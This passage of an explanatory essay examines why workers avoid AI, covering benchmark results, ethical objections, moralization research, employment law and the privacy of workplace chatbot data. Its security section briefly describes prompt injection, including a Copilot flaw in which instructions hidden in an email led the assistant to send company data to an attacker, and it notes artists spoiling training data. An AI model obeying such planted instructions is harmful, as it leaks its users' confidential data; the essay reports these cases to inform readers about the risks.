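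Non-users who had tried AI by February 2026 used software that is now at least ten months old, and in some cases probably years old. AI has improved quickly since then. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects in which an AI's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5% (cited in *DAYJOB*, 2026). In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest model had reached 41.3%.

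AI still often fails at ordinary spreadsheet work. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 spreadsheet requests that professionals in 13 fields had written. Each request came with the complete file and a list of requirements, such as finding every matching entry and nothing else. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met all the requirements in 38.3% of attempts. The median was 19.3%.

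This standard is severe because the requests average about 11 requirements each (791 ÷ 70), and missing one counts as failure. If a model met each requirement independently with the same probability *p*, a pass rate of 38.3% would imply *p*¹¹·³ = 0.383, or a *p* of about 92%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would make the true figure lower. Still, many of the failed attempts were probably mostly right.

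The usefulness of a mostly correct spreadsheet from an AI tool depends on how quickly someone can find the mistake. An analyst who knows the data may spot it in a minute and save an hour, while a payroll clerk who has to check every line may save no time. That clerk would be right to say the tool doesn't save time, even if it used the best model available in late 2026.

Another test, GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version that ranks models against one another, so it does not show how they compare with a person. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, against 1,600 for the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. By the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of 266 points means winning about 82% of direct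 comparisons. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference, and an employee whose company provides a weaker one may fairly judge it unhelpful for work that a better one could have done.

Such tests also leave out much of what people do at work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that self-contained documents and spreadsheets like those in GDPval represent only a slice of an occupation. They leave out knowledge such as which client dislikes long emails or which version of a file is the right one. Progress on spreadsheets also does not help workers such as roofers.

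If an office worker last tried AI in 2024 and decided it didn't fit their work, that judgment is therefore probably out of date for drafting, analysis and slides. It may still be right for work where every detail must be correct. These tests do not measure how often current legal tools invent citations, so they cannot show whether Bloch's complaint applies to those tools.

Better models have not brought in many new users so far. Gallup found that the share of employees who use AI at least a few times a year rose by only three points between February and August 2026, while the share of frequent users rose by four points, to 32%. Either most non-users have not tried the newer tools, or the tools have improved at tasks that their jobs don't involve.

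## What do workers object to when they say they are ethically opposed?

Gallup's published results do not show what ethically opposed workers object to. The 43% of non-users who gave this reason chose an answer that does not specify an objection. In studies that let people explain their objections, the most common were to AI's environmental impact and to the conduct of AI companies, including their use of other people's work to train models. Making models more accurate would not address either objection. But those studies cover small and unusual groups, so they are more useful for identifying the kinds of objections people have than for estimating how common each kind is.

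### What scientists and artists object to

For *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write programs for their research. (Gabrielle O'Brien, the lead researcher, is not the O'Brien of the Associated Press story.) The survey ran in July and August 2025 and included a question much like Gallup's. Scientists who had never tried AI for programming, or had tried it and given up, could explain why in their own words, and 210 did. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into themes, and one answer could fall under several.

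| Reason for not using AI to program | Answers, out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| Want to build or keep their own skills | 45 |
| Ethical concerns | 45 |
| Do not need it | 42 |
| It saves no time | 41 |
| Its code or information is unreliable | 40 |
| Already have other tools or resources | 21 |
| Not familiar with the tools | 19 |
| Privacy | 10 |
| Enjoy programming | 9 |

About 21% of these scientists gave an ethical reason, half the share in Gallup's survey. Some of that difference is probably due to the method, because people mention fewer reasons when they have to think of them and write them down. Only 5% mentioned privacy, compared with 43% in Gallup's survey. So ethical objections seem to come to mind unprompted more readily than privacy concerns, at least among scientists, many of whom work with code and data they intend to publish anyway.

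The researchers also divided the 45 ethical answers by subject:

| Ethical objection | Answers, out of 45 |
| --- | --- |
| Environment and climate | 25 |
| AI companies and how they make and use AI | 24 |
| General mistrust of AI systems | 13 |
| AI will fill the world with worse code | 5 |
| Using AI violates professional standards | 5 |
| People in general will lose the ability to program | 2 |

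These add up to 74, so the average objector gave 1.6 ethical reasons, and at least four people named both the environment and the companies. Answers about companies included complaints that training AI on other people's work is theft or breaks copyright. The mistrust category is less clearly ethical. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a remark that AI is a machine learning algorithm with serious limitations, which could equally count as doubt about its usefulness. Some of Gallup's respondents probably also blurred ethical objections with doubts about usefulness.

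The sample was not random. Nearly all the respondents worked at universities, 843 of the 868 were in the United States, and the largest group was graduate students. Many invitations went to a mailing list at the University of Michigan. I expect these respondents to worry about the climate more than the average American worker does, so the environment might not come first among, say, accountants or hospital clerks.

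In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed an even narrower group, 15 queer artists in the United States recruited through Reddit and Twitter. Eight of the artists never used generative AI, six rarely did, and one sometimes did. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. Their art ranged from video games and musical theatre to crochet and Lego, and some of them probably did not make art as a job.

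These artists described their art as something they do with and for other people, such as fellow fans or a community with a shared history. They thought generative AI worked against those relationships, for example by exploiting workers. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the concern with Keith Haring's *Unfinished Painting*, which he deliberately left incomplete to represent how AIDS cuts lives short. In late 2023 someone posted a version that AI had completed, and many people found it disrespectful to Haring and to others who died of AIDS. A more skillful completion would have been just as offensive, because it would still have filled the space Haring meant to leave empty.

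Many of the artists also avoided AI as a form of collective protest. Taylor and colleagues review earlier research in which other artists went further. Some took their work off public websites so that companies could not train on it, and some fan fiction writers posted sexual material to spoil the training data. These protesters want to change what companies do, so an employer cannot win them over by showing that AI would make their own work easier.

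Two of the nine artists who disliked generative AI still used it on rare occasions, and one of the eight who never used it was neutral about it. In an earlier workshop that Taylor and colleagues describe, queer artists who struggled to use AI in their art found it useful for drafting emails to clients. Someone can object to AI-generated pictures but not mind an AI-generated invoice reminder, which may help explain why a quarter of infrequent users in Gallup's survey said they were ethically opposed.

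### Energy and water

A worker who objects on environmental grounds can accept that a single prompt uses little power and still object to the industry it supports. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, largely because of AI. Growth on that scale can keep fossil-fuel plants running longer, and water-cooled data centers can strain the water supply in dry places. If AI saves a worker only a few minutes on an email, they may not think that justifies even a tiny contribution to these problems.

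The best reply to the environmental objection is that one person's chatbot use contributes very little. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, or about five drops. A car that gets 25 miles to the gallon uses about 1,350 watt-hours of energy per mile, as much as 5,600 of those prompts. Someone who drives to work would therefore save more energy by driving less than by avoiding chatbots.

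This reply is weaker for other kinds of use, since an AI agent that works on a program for hours does far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question. Google's figure also leaves out the energy needed to train the model. Nor does the reply address the objection of people who are boycotting the industry, since they want to withhold their support however little energy each prompt takes.

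But it does bear on some of the objections in the scientists' survey. One respondent wrote that the environmental and social impacts were not worth "the small amount of time they would save me". Another would use AI only if desperate, because of its environmental impact. Both were weighing AI's harms against its benefits, so the size of those harms should matter to them.

### Training on other people's work

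Companies built their models by copying enormous amounts of writing, art and code, mostly without asking or paying the people who made it, and now sell products that compete with those people. On this view, anyone who uses such a product benefits from what was taken, even if their own use is harmless. Taylor and colleagues add the complaint that this is a double standard, because technology platforms have long enforced copyright strictly for large corporations, while AI companies trained on independent artists' work without regard for their consent.

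The usual reply is that learning from published work is not theft. Human writers and painters learn from others without a license, and a model does not normally reproduce the works it was trained on. US courts have partly agreed. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but had no right to build a permanent library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims over the pirated books.

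I think the reply to this objection is weaker than the reply to the environmental one. The comparison with human learning leaves out scale, because no person can read millions of books and then write for millions of customers at once. A court ruling that training is legal does not show that training without consent was fair. In at least one case, the complaint about theft was also partly correct in law.

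An employer could in principle satisfy this objection by providing a tool trained only on licensed or public-domain material. Such tools exist for images. For general office work, a company would probably have to use a much weaker model than the leading ones.

### Harm to other people's jobs

Some workers who feel secure in their own jobs refuse to use AI because it could take work from others. Gallup listed fear for one's own job as a separate reason. A marketing manager who generates an illustration to save an hour or a few hundred dollars may be taking a commission, and possibly a living, away from a freelancer. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that companies in creative industries have begun to use generative AI to replace or reshape artists' jobs.

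One reply is that this argument applies to every labor-saving tool, including the spreadsheet and the word processor, which put many bookkeepers and typists out of work. Those tools also made services cheaper and created other jobs, and few people today think it was wrong to use them. A defender of the objection can answer that AI might affect far more occupations at once, leaving displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into.

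A more practical reply is that one person's refusal does almost nothing for the freelancer if the manager's competitors all use AI. Collective action can do more. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that barred studios from requiring writers to use it. This protected both their jobs and their freedom to refuse. A worker who is mainly concerned about other people's livelihoods is likely to achieve more through a union or professional association than by refusing alone, although someone can do both.

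### Loss of skill and honest effort

In the scientists' survey, as many people wanted to protect their own skills as had ethical concerns. O'Brien and colleagues counted these as separate themes, but none of the answers Gallup has reported clearly covers protecting one's skills, so workers with that concern may have chosen ethical opposition. The concern becomes ethical when other people depend on the skill. An engineer who signs off on a calculation, or a scientist who publishes one, vouches for it, and someone who never learned to do the work cannot properly check it.

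There is decent evidence for this worry. O'Brien and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by researchers at Anthropic, a company with a commercial interest in a different result. Programmers who used an AI assistant understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not finish significantly faster on average.

Among surveyed scientists who used AI, the best single predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of AI-generated code they usually accepted at once, which explained about 10% of the variation. Scientists who had less programming experience or made less use of practices such as testing and code review also felt more productive. They may have gained the most, since beginners have the most to gain from help, or they may have been the least likely to notice mistakes. The survey did not measure code quality, so it does not show which explanation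 is right.

Kate Manne, a philosophy professor, objects to students having AI write their essays. Manne assigns essays only because writing teaches people to argue and think, and argues that students who use AI this way miss that learning. Manne cites an MIT study in which people who wrote essays with a language model did worse over four months than people who wrote without help.

The best reply to the worry that AI keeps people from learning is that most work, unlike a class assignment, is done for the result. A customer who orders a report wants the report and does not care whether the analyst learned from writing it. Skills also lose value as tools change, as long division has for accountants. The worry applies most to trainees, who need the practice, and to anyone who has to catch the tool's errors, but it is weak for an experienced nurse who uses AI to tidy up notes.

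A related objection is that using AI is a kind of cheating. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* describes four studies with 1,219 people in three countries. Participants judged someone who completed a task with AI to have a worse moral character than someone who did it unaided. According to the paper's subtitle, perceptions of effort explain this. People seem to see hard work as a sign of good character, so a worker may avoid AI because it feels dishonest to accept credit for work that took no effort, or because colleagues would think less of them. Workers who disclose that they used AI avoid the dishonesty but can still seem lazy.

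Effort can also be part of what makes an activity worth doing. *Against Frictionless AI*, a paper discussed in the Decoding the Gurus podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* (2026), makes this argument about thinking, writing and social contact. Inzlicht, a psychologist who co-wrote the paper, is generally impatient with moral opposition to AI, so people who don't reject AI can share this concern.

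### Human dignity

On this view, people owe it to each other to do some tasks themselves. A manager who has to dismiss someone should choose the words, and a judge who sends someone to prison should have thought about the case. Software that produces the same words has not thought about anyone, cannot be ashamed of a mistake and cannot answer for it. Using it treats the recipient as an item to process, even if the result is accurate.

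I think this is a good argument against certain uses of AI at work but a poor one against AI at work in general. Using AI to format a spreadsheet doesn't affect anyone's dignity. If AI lets a social worker spend less time on paperwork and more with clients, it arguably serves the clients' dignity. The objection also applies to many practices older than AI, such as form letters and call-center scripts.

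Someone with a broader objection could answer that harmless uses of AI make harmful ones more likely. A company that starts by using AI for spreadsheets may later use it for performance reviews, and employees already used to the tool will find it harder to object. Whether that happens depends mostly on the employer's rules, so a firm limit on which decisions AI may make would address much of the concern.

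### Would evidence change their minds?

Most of the replies above assume that an objector wants to know how much harm AI does. To test this kind of assumption, psychologists ask people who oppose something whether they would still oppose it if it turned out to be safe and beneficial. Those who say yes show consequence insensitivity, which psychologists treat as a sign of moral conviction rather than practical judgment.

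*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, applies this test to AI. It reports four studies, one of them in several parts.

Study 1 of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* measured moral language in nearly 70,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, taken from a large collection of American English. Headlines about AI were about as moralized as those about vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies that many people oppose on moral grounds. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, according to another version of the paper. Editors choose headlines to attract readers, so this is evidence about news coverage and only indirectly about what workers think.

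Studies 2a, 2b and 3 asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal work and romantic companionship. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents met three criteria for moral opposition: consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity (they considered a little as wrong as a lot) and universalism (they thought it wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs).

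If "most" means more than half, committed moral opponents made up at least 3% of Americans for the least opposed use and at least 22% for the most opposed one. For every use in the studies, a majority of Americans were not opposed, and for some uses very few were.

An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. This was not true of the fourth use it covered, which was probably chatbots. If so, the exception was the use closest to what Gallup's respondents had in mind, since chatbots are the most common kind of AI at work.

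The researchers also tested whether people judge each use of AI separately. They used structural equation models to check whether hidden variables could explain why answers to different questions go together. A single variable, a general moral attitude to AI, explained the pattern best. People who condemned AI art also tended to condemn AI in law, although the risks and benefits of the two have little in common.

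When asked why, the moral opponents mostly gave practical reasons. The researchers think the moral reaction comes first and people then look for arguments to support it. This would explain why some people raise a new objection as soon as someone answers the last one.

I find this plausible for some people, but both results can be explained without it. People who distrust AI companies would also have a single attitude to all their products, and that distrust could be entirely reasonable. People with a moral objection can also have sincere practical concerns, just as someone who thinks smoking is a vice can also be right that it causes cancer.

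**Study 4** tested behavior by giving participants from Studies 2b and 3, 75 and 573 days later, a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had moralized AI more in the earlier survey used it less. A one-standard-deviation increase in moralization score corresponded to a 42% decrease in AI use.

The abstract does not specify what the 42% is a percentage of, and the possible meanings are far apart. Suppose that half of the people with an average score used AI in the task. Among people one standard deviation above the average:

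- 29% would use it if the share of users falls by 42% of its value (50% × 0.58).
- About 37% would use it if the odds fall by 42%, which is how researchers often report results of this type (odds of 1 become 0.58, and 0.58 ÷ 1.58 = 0.37).
- 8% would use it if the share falls by 42 percentage points.

The last reading is unlikely because it could not be true for many starting shares. Under either of the other readings, the effect is substantial, but many people with strong moral views would still use AI when it benefited them.

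The study's best feature is that the researchers, unlike Gallup, measured the attitude before the behavior, in some cases more than a year and a half before. This still does not prove that the attitude caused the behavior, because people who moralize AI may also be less practiced with it or expect worse results from it, and either would make them use it less.

### The case that objections do respond to risks and benefits

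Eriksson and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion for anyone who wants to persuade objectors. For *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), they registered their analysis plan in advance and asked a representative sample of 587 people in the US to judge 100 uses of AI. Five perceptions predicted how acceptable people found a use: how risky, beneficial, dishonest and unnatural it seemed, and how much they thought it reduced accountability.

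Risk and benefit can be on that list even if opponents ignore them, because the two studies address different questions. Eriksson and colleagues explain why people accept some uses and reject others. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues look only at people who already oppose a use, and ask what could make them stop opposing it. This minority may be insensitive to risk even if the public in general is not.

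The study by Eriksson and colleagues also leaves the direction of cause uncertain. People may rate AI companions as risky because they find them repellent. If so, evidence of low risk would change the rating but not the repulsion. An experiment that gave people new information about the risks and then asked them again would be a better test than either study.

An employer could address two of the other three perceptions. Telling customers when they are dealing with AI makes its use less dishonest, and naming a person who answers for the result restores accountability. Little besides time seems likely to make a use feel less unnatural.

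### A principled objection can still depend on facts

People can be consequence insensitive without being irrational. Most of us are consequence insensitive about something. Someone who refuses to buy goods made with slave labor will not reconsider on learning that the goods are cheap and well made, and we would think less of a person who did. Many philosophers defend deontological views, which judge acts by duties and rights and not only by their results.

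In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that a deontological objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it actually is, given what we know about AI and how people come to moralize things. That seems the right question to me, and the answer depends on which objection someone has.

A person might oppose AI because companies trained it on stolen books. If told to imagine that AI is safe and beneficial, this person should still object, because safety and benefits don't affect whether the authors consented. The test would correctly count them as insensitive to consequences. But they may be sensitive to other evidence, and might happily use a model if its maker had paid for every book.

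Environmental objections are different. If AI were safe and beneficial in every respect, it would do no net harm to the climate, and the objection would no longer apply. Someone who says that they would oppose it anyway probably has another reason or does not believe the premise. Survey respondents often struggle to accept a premise they think is false, so a person who is sure that AI is harmful may be restating that belief. The share of people who would oppose AI whatever its effects is therefore probably smaller than the share who say they would.

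If more than half of the 43% are consequence insensitive, as opponents were in the moralization studies, then more than a fifth of non-users with AI available would keep their objection even if AI were safe and beneficial. I would guess the true figure is lower, because Gallup's respondents said they were opposed to using AI, which is weaker than wanting nobody to use it, and some may have meant little more than unease.

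Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, worries about what happens when such critics withdraw. The people who care most about consent or accountability would press hardest for rules about them. If every worker with ethical objections declines to join a trial of AI, the people who decide how to use it will be those who saw no problem.

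### When an employer must respect the objection

A US employer can generally require its staff to use AI, just as it can require them to use a particular email program. The main exception is religious. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate a worker's religious beliefs and practices unless doing so would cause "undue hardship" to the business.

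Until 2023, many courts let an employer refuse a religious accommodation that would impose more than a trivial burden. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Groff v. DeJoy*, the case of a postal worker who would not deliver packages on Sundays. An employer must now show that the burden would be substantial in the overall context of its business. Coworkers' dislike of a religion, or of accommodating it, does not count toward that burden.

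How the test applies to AI depends on the worker's job. A large company could hardly claim a substantial burden if one accountant in a department of 50 wrote emails without a chatbot. It would have a stronger case if the worker's whole job was to supervise AI agents, or if working without AI took twice as long and others had to make up the difference. The employer may also choose among reasonable accommodations, so a worker who asks for an exemption might instead be transferred to other duties.

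In May 2026 the engineer Erin Maus obtained a religious exemption from using AI at work, which shows that such a request can succeed even in a technical job, where employers have the most reason to want AI used. But one employer's exemption does not bind others, and the legal rules still come mainly from disputes over Sabbath work, dress and vaccines.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI may encourage more requests for religious accommodation. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, and a worker can cite one to show that an objection has a religious basis. A Catholic does not have to prove that the Church forbids chatbots, because the law protects an individual's sincere belief even if the person's church does not share it. But agreeing with the pope's concerns about AI does not by itself give a Catholic a religious duty to avoid it. An employer with good reason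 for doubt can ask whether the belief is sincere and whether it conflicts with the task.

Title VII can also protect workers without a religion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law, counts moral or ethical beliefs as religious if a person holds them with the strength of traditional religious views. It does not count social, political or economic philosophies, or personal preferences. Courts also tend to ask whether a belief concerns fundamental questions such as the meaning of life and death. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against a hospital worker who had refused a flu vaccine. It found that his belief that the vaccine might do more harm than good was medical, not religious.

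The two most common objections in the scientists' survey would probably not meet that standard. Concern about carbon emissions looks like a political or scientific view, and concern about copyright looks like an economic one. An objection based on human dignity is more likely to qualify, especially if it belongs to a wider set of beliefs about what people are for.

The law therefore gives more protection to the kind of objection that evidence is least likely to change. An employer can use figures to answer a worker who says that AI's benefits don't justify its environmental harm, and the worker has no right to an exemption if the figures are unpersuasive. A worker who says that God forbids using AI does have a right to accommodation, unless it would cause the employer undue hardship, and doesn't have to debate AI's energy use to get it.

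Secular objectors have some other protection if they act together. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, unionized or not, when they jointly raise concerns about their working conditions, and concerns about AI's effect on their jobs would often qualify. The Act does not generally entitle them to refuse the part of their work that involves AI while continuing to do the rest. For that they would need an agreement with their employer, such as the one the screenwriters won.

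## What are the privacy and security concerns, and are they well founded?

Concerns about data privacy, security and compliance are almost as common among people who use AI occasionally (38%) as among non-users (43%). Kemp suggests that such concerns can influence how often people use AI once they have started. They probably also influence what people use it for. An accountant who worries about client data can still ask a chatbot how to write a spreadsheet formula without including the client's figures.

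Public sector workers show a similar pattern. In March 2025, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 of them in ten countries, including 950 in the United States. More than 70% of both users and non-users were concerned about the security and privacy of AI systems. The respondents came from a paid online panel and do not represent all public employees, so the similarity between users and non-users is more informative than the 70% figure.

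Gallup's answer option also combines worries about privacy, security and compliance. Privacy covers information about people, such as a patient's history or an employee's chats, which a manager might read. Security means keeping data from people who should not have it. Compliance means obeying laws, contracts and company rules, which an employee can break without harming anyone. The 43% could reflect mostly one of these worries or a mixture, and the remedies differ. For example, a more secure tool would not help an employee whose main worry is that a manager will read their chats.

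### What can happen to text that a worker enters

When an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot and asks for a polite reply, the text goes to the provider's computers. How the provider handles it depends largely on the type of account. An employee who opens a personal account, free or paid, accepts the provider's consumer terms, while a business account comes with a contract between the provider and the employer.

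The table compares the current terms of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The training rules come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. The storage rules come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and from two Anthropic pages, *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*

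| | Personal account | Business account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the organization opts in |
| Anthropic: training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the organization opts in |
| OpenAI: storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The same, unless the employer sets its own limit |
| Anthropic: storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |

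Both companies keep some chats longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic, for example, keeps a chat from either type of account for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the rules. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation also doesn't delete files the user saved separately.

People may also read the text. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors see personal chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and that Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, but the customer's name presumably stays in the complaint. Both companies tell users not to enter confidential or sensitive information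 that they would not want a reviewer to see.

Even after a user opts out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates a reply in it with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic's terms have a similar exception. Opting out stops future use of the data but does not undo past training. Anthropic, for example, does not remove a user's data from models it has already trained.

The fear that a model will repeat a company's secrets to a competitor has some basis, since researchers have got models to reproduce passages from their training data. But models mostly memorize text that appears many times in that data, and one customer's complaint would probably appear only once. OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. A leak of this kind is probably among the least likely things to go wrong with the complaint.

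A court can also order a company to hand over chats. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes how a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT logs in a copyright case. The judge found that anonymizing the logs and restricting their use by court order sufficiently reduced the privacy risk. For part of 2025, another order in the dispute made OpenAI keep consumer chats it would normally have deleted.

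But courts do not grant every such request. In the same case, the judge refused to make the New York Times produce records of its own AI use, because they were not relevant to the main issue and lawyers would have needed more than 1,300 hours to review about 80,000 entries.

An individual employee's chats are more likely to be exposed through a search of their own devices. The Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* describes a Washington Post review that found a dozen court cases in two years in which public records cited chatbot transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from users' devices. A dozen cases is very few for products with hundreds of millions of users, although a search of public records and local news would miss most cases.

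AI agents add a further risk because they can open files and take actions. A chatbot has only what the employee pastes into it, while an agent connected to the company's email can read thousands of messages. The agent may also follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email, an attack called prompt injection. Google warns that Gemini may unexpectedly share a user's data with third parties, and that connecting outside apps can expose passwords and accounts.

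### How many employees enter company data into unapproved tools?

Many employees do what the providers advise against. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, reported some of the surveys below. The others appeared in the trade outlets MarketingProfs (*The Use of Unapproved AI Tools by Employees*), SecurityInfoWatch (*Survey*) and TechIntelPro.

| Survey | Sample | Finding | Reported by |
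| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, 2025 | 6,500 people in seven countries | 43% of AI users share sensitive work information with AI without their employer's knowledge | ASIS International |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | 59% use AI tools their employer has not approved; three-quarters of those may have shared sensitive information | MarketingProfs |
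| Anagram, July 2025 | 500 full-time US employees | 58% have pasted sensitive data into language models; 45% have used banned AI tools | SecurityInfoWatch |
| BlackFog, published January 2026 | 2,000 UK and US employees | 33% have put research or data sets into unapproved tools, and 27% employee details such as pay | TechIntelPro |

These percentages are too high for the US workforce as a whole. Gallup found that only 46% of employees used any AI at work in late 2025, so 59% can hardly have been using unapproved AI. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) reports that 86% of BlackFog's respondents used AI for work every week. In Gallup's survey, only 28% used it a few times a week or more. The surveys must have reached far more AI users than a random sample would. BlackFog and Anagram also sell security products or training, so they benefit from alarming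 results.

If 43% of AI users share sensitive information without their employer's knowledge, and half of US employees use AI, then roughly a fifth of all employees share such information. This estimate may be too high, because Gallup counts people who use AI only a few times a year as users, and because respondents decide for themselves what counts as sensitive.

Workers who use AI tools without approval often do so through personal accounts. According to *Shadow AI Threats Grow*, 58% of employees who use unapproved tools rely on free versions. Cyberhaven, which sells software for tracking company data, says about 32% of workplace ChatGPT use goes through personal accounts. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 70% of US public sector respondents had used generative AI, while 32% said their organization had adopted AI. They conclude that many such workers are probably using consumer tools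 under consumer terms.

Those terms put most of the risk on the employee. Anyone who submits text to a personal Claude account promises that they have the rights and permissions needed to do so, and an employee with a client's file may not have them. Where the law allows, Anthropic also limits its liability to $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater.

Bosses are often the least cautious about privacy and security. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 93% of the executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved AI tools. Among all users of such tools in that survey, 57% said their direct manager knew and approved. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and other top executives agreed that speed outweighs privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

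Some of these uploads have become public scandals. In October 2025, the government of New South Wales in Australia disclosed that a contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT in March without permission. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and included personal details of up to 3,000 people who had applied to a flood recovery program. In January 2026, Politico reported that the acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency had put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT. Officials did not report that an outsider had obtained the material in either case, but the agencies lost control over it, which is enough to breach many laws and contracts.

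### What an approved tool changes

A business account removes or reduces several of these risks. The provider agrees not to train on the company's data, and the employer can often decide how long to keep it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also describes encryption, controls on who can use which features, and, for some customers, a choice of the country where their data is stored. A company that keeps its email and files on Microsoft's or Google's servers already accepts the ordinary risks of storing data with another firm. Adding that firm's chatbot under a similar contract creates less new risk than many employees may think.

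Some data retention is hard to avoid even for large customers. Anthropic has agreements with certain organizations to store none of their prompts or replies. Starting June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) overrides these agreements for its most capable models and requires all prompts and replies to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic says this is because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Its staff cannot read the stored text by default, but a few approved reviewers can if, for example, an automated system flags it. A bank that wants no retention must therefore use a weaker model or another provider.

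A business account can also give the employee less privacy from the employer. Anthropic's terms require organizations to tell their staff that the employer can access and control what they submit. Even a personal account may come under the employer's control if the employee opened it with a work email address. If an employee asks the company chatbot about burnout or a pay dispute, someone at work could read the conversation.

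A contract also does not prevent software flaws. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions, and when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could send company data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

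Two months later, criminals did succeed in stealing digital keys belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy customer records from hundreds of companies that had connected it to their databases. These companies had chosen the tool themselves, and several were cybersecurity firms. In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let Copilot summarize emails that customers had labeled confidential and configured it to skip, although it gave the summaries only to people who already had access to the emails.

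Privacy and security concerns are well founded when workers enter confidential text into a personal AI account, or when AI agents have broad access to company files. They are much less well founded for ordinary chats in a business account, where most of the remaining risks also come with any online office software.

### May a lawyer enter a client's details?

Suppose a lawyer wants a chatbot to soften a letter about a client's dispute, much as Elizabeth Bloch does with ChatGPT. The lawyer's main duty here is confidentiality. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, which most states have adopted in some form, bars lawyers from revealing information about a client's case without the client's informed consent, with limited exceptions. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure. The rule covers the client's name and the facts of the dispute, even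 if they aren't secret.

If a lawyer uses a personal AI account to work on a client letter, the provider may train on the letter and its staff may read it. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from it. Without that consent, the lawyer should leave the client's information out.

Using a personal account could also endanger attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep confidential legal advice from an opponent. The leading case is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude on his own initiative to prepare reports on his defense. Federal agents found 31 documents from these chats when they searched his home.

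Judge Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's chats with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's own lawyers had not told him to use it. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties. If Heppner entered privileged information from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege on it.

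Heppner was a client, though, and the ruling leaves open what happens when a lawyer uses AI and whether a non-public tool would change the result (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). NAAG (2026), a publication of the association of state attorneys general, notes that in the same month another federal court reached the opposite conclusion about AI material.

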